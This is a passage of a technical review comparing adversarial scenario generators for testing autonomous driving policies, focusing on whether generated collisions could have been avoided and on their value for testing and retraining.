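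The standard may even be lower than what ordinary human drivers achieve. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* applied the regulation's two models to 38 recorded cut-ins that had nearly ended in a crash. One model generally braked later than the human drivers and crashed in three of the cases where they had avoided a crash.

### CARS replays the crash with another driver

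CARS, the method of Xiao and colleagues, first chooses an adversary using a classifier that scores the surrounding vehicles at every step on 13 measurements, such as distance and closing speed. It switches to a new adversary only after that vehicle has scored highest for five steps in a row. Such switches happened in 12% to 16% of runs.

A diffusion model then controls the adversary. It starts with random noise and removes it in stages until a two-second sequence of accelerations and turns remains. Xiao and colleagues trained the model on recorded traffic, then trained it further with PPO to make collisions more likely. The reward increases when the adversary approaches or hits the tested car, and includes a penalty for time.

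Xiao and colleagues call this objective "attribution-aware", but the printed reward does not depend on whether the crash was avoidable. They test that after training by replaying the crash. In the replay, the adversary repeats its recorded movements and the tested car follows its recorded path, but the Fuzzy Safety Model controls the car's braking. If the collision no longer happens, they attribute it to the tested policy.

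The tests used nuScenes, a set of urban driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. The table gives the share of each generator's collisions that three reference drivers would have avoided. The last column gives the share of time steps in which the adversary accelerated or turned implausibly hard.

| Generator | Fuzzy model | Japanese driver model | RSS | Implausible steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
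| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36.4% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| Rule-based interception | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73.1% |
| CARS, simplified | 45.2% | 35.5% | 53.2% | 27.4% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |

The simplified version replaces the full model's mixture of eight bell curves with a single one. Its share of avoidable collisions is about half as large, which suggests that the full version succeeds because its adversary moves plausibly rather than because of the behavior its reward encourages. SafeSim's share is calculated from only about 29 collisions, so the true value could be roughly 27% to 63%, but even 63% is well below CARS's share.

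Changing only the reference driver raises the share of CARS collisions judged avoidable from 79.7% to 97.1%. Of its 408 collisions, 73.8% were avoidable for all three drivers and 2.2% for none. Under the fuzzy model, the avoidable share fell to 76.4% on Chinese highways and 57.5% at German roundabouts, where a driver who can only brake has fewer ways to avoid a collision.

Xiao and colleagues argue that 88.7% is a lower limit on the share of avoidable collisions because the reference driver cannot steer. The braking rule, as printed, also suggests an undercount, because the driver brakes only while the adversary is moving sideways towards the tested car. It would not brake for a car that stops straight ahead, so the replay would classify that crash as unavoidable.

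However, the lower limit is not guaranteed, because the replay formula can also classify some unavoidable collisions as avoidable. It subtracts the reference driver's braking from the tested car's recorded speed, which may already have been falling. If the tested car was braking at 5 metres per second squared and the reference driver adds 6, the replayed car slows at 11, which is more than ordinary tyres usually allow on a dry road.

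The replay tests only whether a crash could have been avoided. When a reckless cut-in leads to a crash that a careful driver would have avoided, CARS therefore treats it the same as a crash caused by tailgating.

### SaFeR keeps an escape route open

Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, check avoidability before each move instead of after the crash. They define the value of a situation $s$ as

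$$V(s)=\min_{\pi}\max_{t}h(s_t),$$

where $h$ is 16 if the two cars are within 0.3 metres of each other and −1 otherwise. The minimum covers every way the tested car could drive. If $V$ is zero or less, at least one of them avoids the adversary for the whole episode. Cui and colleagues call the set of such situations the Largest Feasible Region.

Trying every way of driving is impossible, so $V$ is estimated with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored experience without new trials. The data are 300,000 interactions in which one of two driving policies controlled the tested car. $V$ should describe the best possible response, but an ordinary average over these data would describe how the two policies usually fare. The training loss therefore weights errors four times as heavily when the estimate is above an action's value as when it is below, which pulls the estimate towards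 the values of the safer actions.

A simplified example shows that this pull may be too weak. Suppose a share $p$ of the recorded actions in some situation lead to safety, with a value of −1, and the rest lead to a collision, with a value of 16. The estimate settles where

$$0.8\,p\,(V+1)=0.2\,(1-p)\,(16-V).$$

The estimate is zero or less only if $p$ is at least 80%. If half the actions are safe, the estimate is 2.4, so the method wrongly treats the situation as hopeless and discards a useful test. The network can also make the opposite error in situations unlike its training data and let an unavoidable crash through.

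The adversary itself does not learn from rewards. Twice a second, a traffic model trained on recorded driving ranks 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate for the adversary, and SaFeR chooses among the 20 most likely. Of those that keep the tested car inside the region, it picks the one that brings the adversary closest to that car. If none keeps it inside, SaFeR picks the one with the lowest estimated $V$.

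Cui and colleagues ran each method on 1,000 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo. They measured how often the adversary hit a car that repeated its recorded drive without reacting, and how often the car survived when a planner called DiffusionPlanner drove it.

| Method | Hits a car that does not react | Planner survives |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% |
| ReGentS | 73.3% | 51.0% |
| SafeSim | 61.6% | 54.9% |
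| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% |
| SaFeR without the region | 82.7% | 52.7% |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% |

A harmless scene also counts as survived, so both columns are needed. If both rates cover the same scenes, at least 62.6% of SaFeR's scenes were dangerous to a passive car but survivable for the planner. That share is at most 32.4% for ADV-BMT and at most 52.7% without the region. The region therefore raises the share, as Cui and colleagues intended.

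But with a survival rate of 86.5%, SaFeR made this planner fail in at most 13.5% of scenes. The planner also supplied part of the data for the region, so the region may fit its abilities unusually well. A developer who wants to find failures would need the same test with other policies, especially weaker ones. In the intersection examples, the adversary does not give way, so a collision there would be avoidable but the adversary's fault.

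### ScenePilot searches near the physical limit

In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) object to learned regions of this kind, specifically the one in FREA, whose estimation method SaFeR adopts. They argue that such a region depends on the driving policy that produced the data, and that a better driver might escape from situations outside it. ScenePilot therefore calculates the limit of what is avoidable from physics and looks for situations just inside that limit where the tested policy still crashes.

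For each direction, along the road and across it, Ruan and colleagues start from the RSS safe distance but remove the reaction time and assume the hardest possible braking. They credit the tested car with any room it could gain by moving in the other direction, then express what is still missing as a fraction of the required distance. With shortfalls $x$ and $y$, the feasibility score is

$$\sigma=1-\sqrt{x^2+y^2}.$$

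Shortfalls of 60% and 80% give a score of exactly zero. Ruan and colleagues treat a negative score as an unavoidable crash.

Meanwhile, a small neural network learns to predict the tested car's risk of collision. Training usually pushes the adversary to raise this risk, but if $\sigma$ is below a threshold $\varepsilon$ at the current or next step, training pushes the adversary to raise $\sigma$ instead. The threshold moves repeatedly from 0 to 0.35. Collisions become rarer as a higher threshold makes the adversary leave the tested car more room. In some of the generated scenarios, the adversary caused a collision in 37.6% of episodes with a threshold between 0 and 0.1, 10.7% with one between 0.2 and 0.3, and none at 0.35.

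The main experiment used eight traffic situations in CARLA, with ten routes each. For each route, Ruan and colleagues kept the ten most dangerous of 3,000 training episodes and replayed them with three driving policies. The policies crashed in 89.3% of replays, compared with 83.1% for ChatScene, the strongest of seven other generators. In the red-light situation, the crash rate fell from 93% with both training signals to 75% with feasibility alone and 37% with risk alone.

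These policies received only four numbers: the distance to the next point on the route, the car's speed, its rate of turning, and whether there was a vehicle in front. They could not directly detect a car approaching from the side. Many of the crashes may therefore have been avoidable in principle, but not by any policy with those inputs, in which case the remedy would be better sensing. In a separate test on unprotected left turns, TransFuser and CARLA's autopilot, which had more information, crashed much less often, in 16% and 11% of cases respectively.

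The physical limit also assumes weaker braking than a real car has. The settings allow the tested car to brake at only 3 metres per second squared, so it would need 37.5 metres to stop from 15 metres per second. The score therefore rejects many situations in which a real car could brake in time, and the search steers away from them. Ruan and colleagues report fewer physically invalid moments than ChatScene, but they measure validity with the same score that trained the adversary, so this is not an independent check.

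### Do unsolvable scenarios harm training?

A common reason to filter out unavoidable collisions is that the driving policy will be retrained on the failures. If a car crashes whatever it does, every action earns the same penalty, so the policy has nothing to learn from the episode, except perhaps to drive so slowly that it rarely gets into such situations.

*From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses a generator that proposes 32 trajectories for one adversarial car. A rule-based expert then drives the tested car against each trajectory, which counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. Adjusting the generator to make solvable trajectories more likely reduced the number of unsolvable ones from 606 to 20. The average shortest time to collision barely changed, at about 0.58 seconds.

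Driving policies were then trained on 382 recorded scenes and tested on 98 others. The figures after the plus-minus signs show how much the results varied.

| Training scenarios | Crashes, normal traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic | Route completed, normal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7 ± 2.7% | 40.3 ± 1.5% | 73.7% |
| Ordinary adversarial | 16.0 ± 1.3% | 35.8 ± 2.0% | 75.7% |
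| Solvable adversarial | 14.8 ± 2.6% | 33.3 ± 1.3% | 77.8% |
| Solvable, chosen to suit the policy | 11.8 ± 1.8% | 31.4 ± 3.5% | 79.3% |

Training on ordinary adversarial scenarios, including unsolvable ones, still led to fewer crashes than training on recorded traffic. The cars also completed more of their routes, which is the opposite of what overcautious driving would cause. Using solvable scenarios reduced crashes in normal traffic by only another 1.2 percentage points, which is well within the variation. The policy did learn faster with them, needing 27% fewer steps to bring its crash rate below 16%. The larger drop in crashes came from choosing scenarios that the policy was likely to fail at its current stage of training.

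The small effect is less surprising given that 96% of the generator's trajectories were already solvable before the adjustment. A generator such as STRIVE might do much more harm, since most of its collisions could not be avoided by any reference driver, but Mei and colleagues did not test such a generator.

The expert can misclassify both avoidable and unavoidable collisions. It has access to every other car's future path, so it can brake for a vehicle before that vehicle starts to pull out. It may therefore avoid an obstacle that appears 10 metres ahead when no real car could. The expert also responds to danger only by braking or accelerating, so it fails in scenarios where swerving would have prevented the collision.

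Filtering out unavoidable crashes does not prevent overcaution either. One follower that Kuutti and colleagues retrained kept an impractically long gap, even though its adversaries caused collisions that were normally avoidable. Ruan and colleagues had a similar problem when retraining a policy on ScenePilot's scenarios. Its crash rate fell from 85.4% to 7.2%, but long training could produce a car that simply stopped. They therefore considered only versions that completed more than 30% of the route, a low bar for useful driving. A training reward that also penalises slow progress addresses the cause more directly than filtering does.

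### What blameless crashes are worth

Filtering out unavoidable collisions saves engineers' time. If reviewing a collision takes ten minutes, reviewing 1,000 takes 167 hours. At STRIVE's rate, about 155 of those hours would be spent on crashes that the fuzzy model could not have avoided, compared with 19 at CARS's rate. But a developer can filter just as well by replaying the collisions after the search, without changing the generator, so building avoidability into the search mainly saves simulator time.

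Crashes that are not the tested car's fault are most worth keeping when the car could have avoided them. Real drivers cut in and run red lights, and passengers are hurt whoever is to blame. A policy that does not give up its right of way to avoid a crash is dangerous, even though it is not legally at fault. CARS, SaFeR and ScenePilot keep these collisions because they filter by avoidability. A filter based on fault would remove them, and the penalty for aggressive manoeuvres in STARS discourages adversaries from causing many of these collisions.

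Unavoidable crashes are less useful, but they can still separate a good policy from a bad one if the tester measures impact speed. When the obstacle appears 10 metres ahead, immediate braking cuts the impact speed from 15 to 9.2 metres per second and removes 62% of the kinetic energy. A policy that doesn't brake because it cannot stop in time has a serious flaw, and a tester who looks only at avoidable crashes might never find it. Measuring impact speed also matters for deliberate attacks, since an attacker can choose a collision that no driver could avoid.

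It is therefore better to label each collision than to delete it. Mistakes such as tailgating need to be fixed in the policy, while avoidable crashes caused by others test defensive driving. Crashes that no driver could avoid belong in a test of impact speed, and there is little reason to include them in a failure rate or in training that rewards only avoiding a collision.
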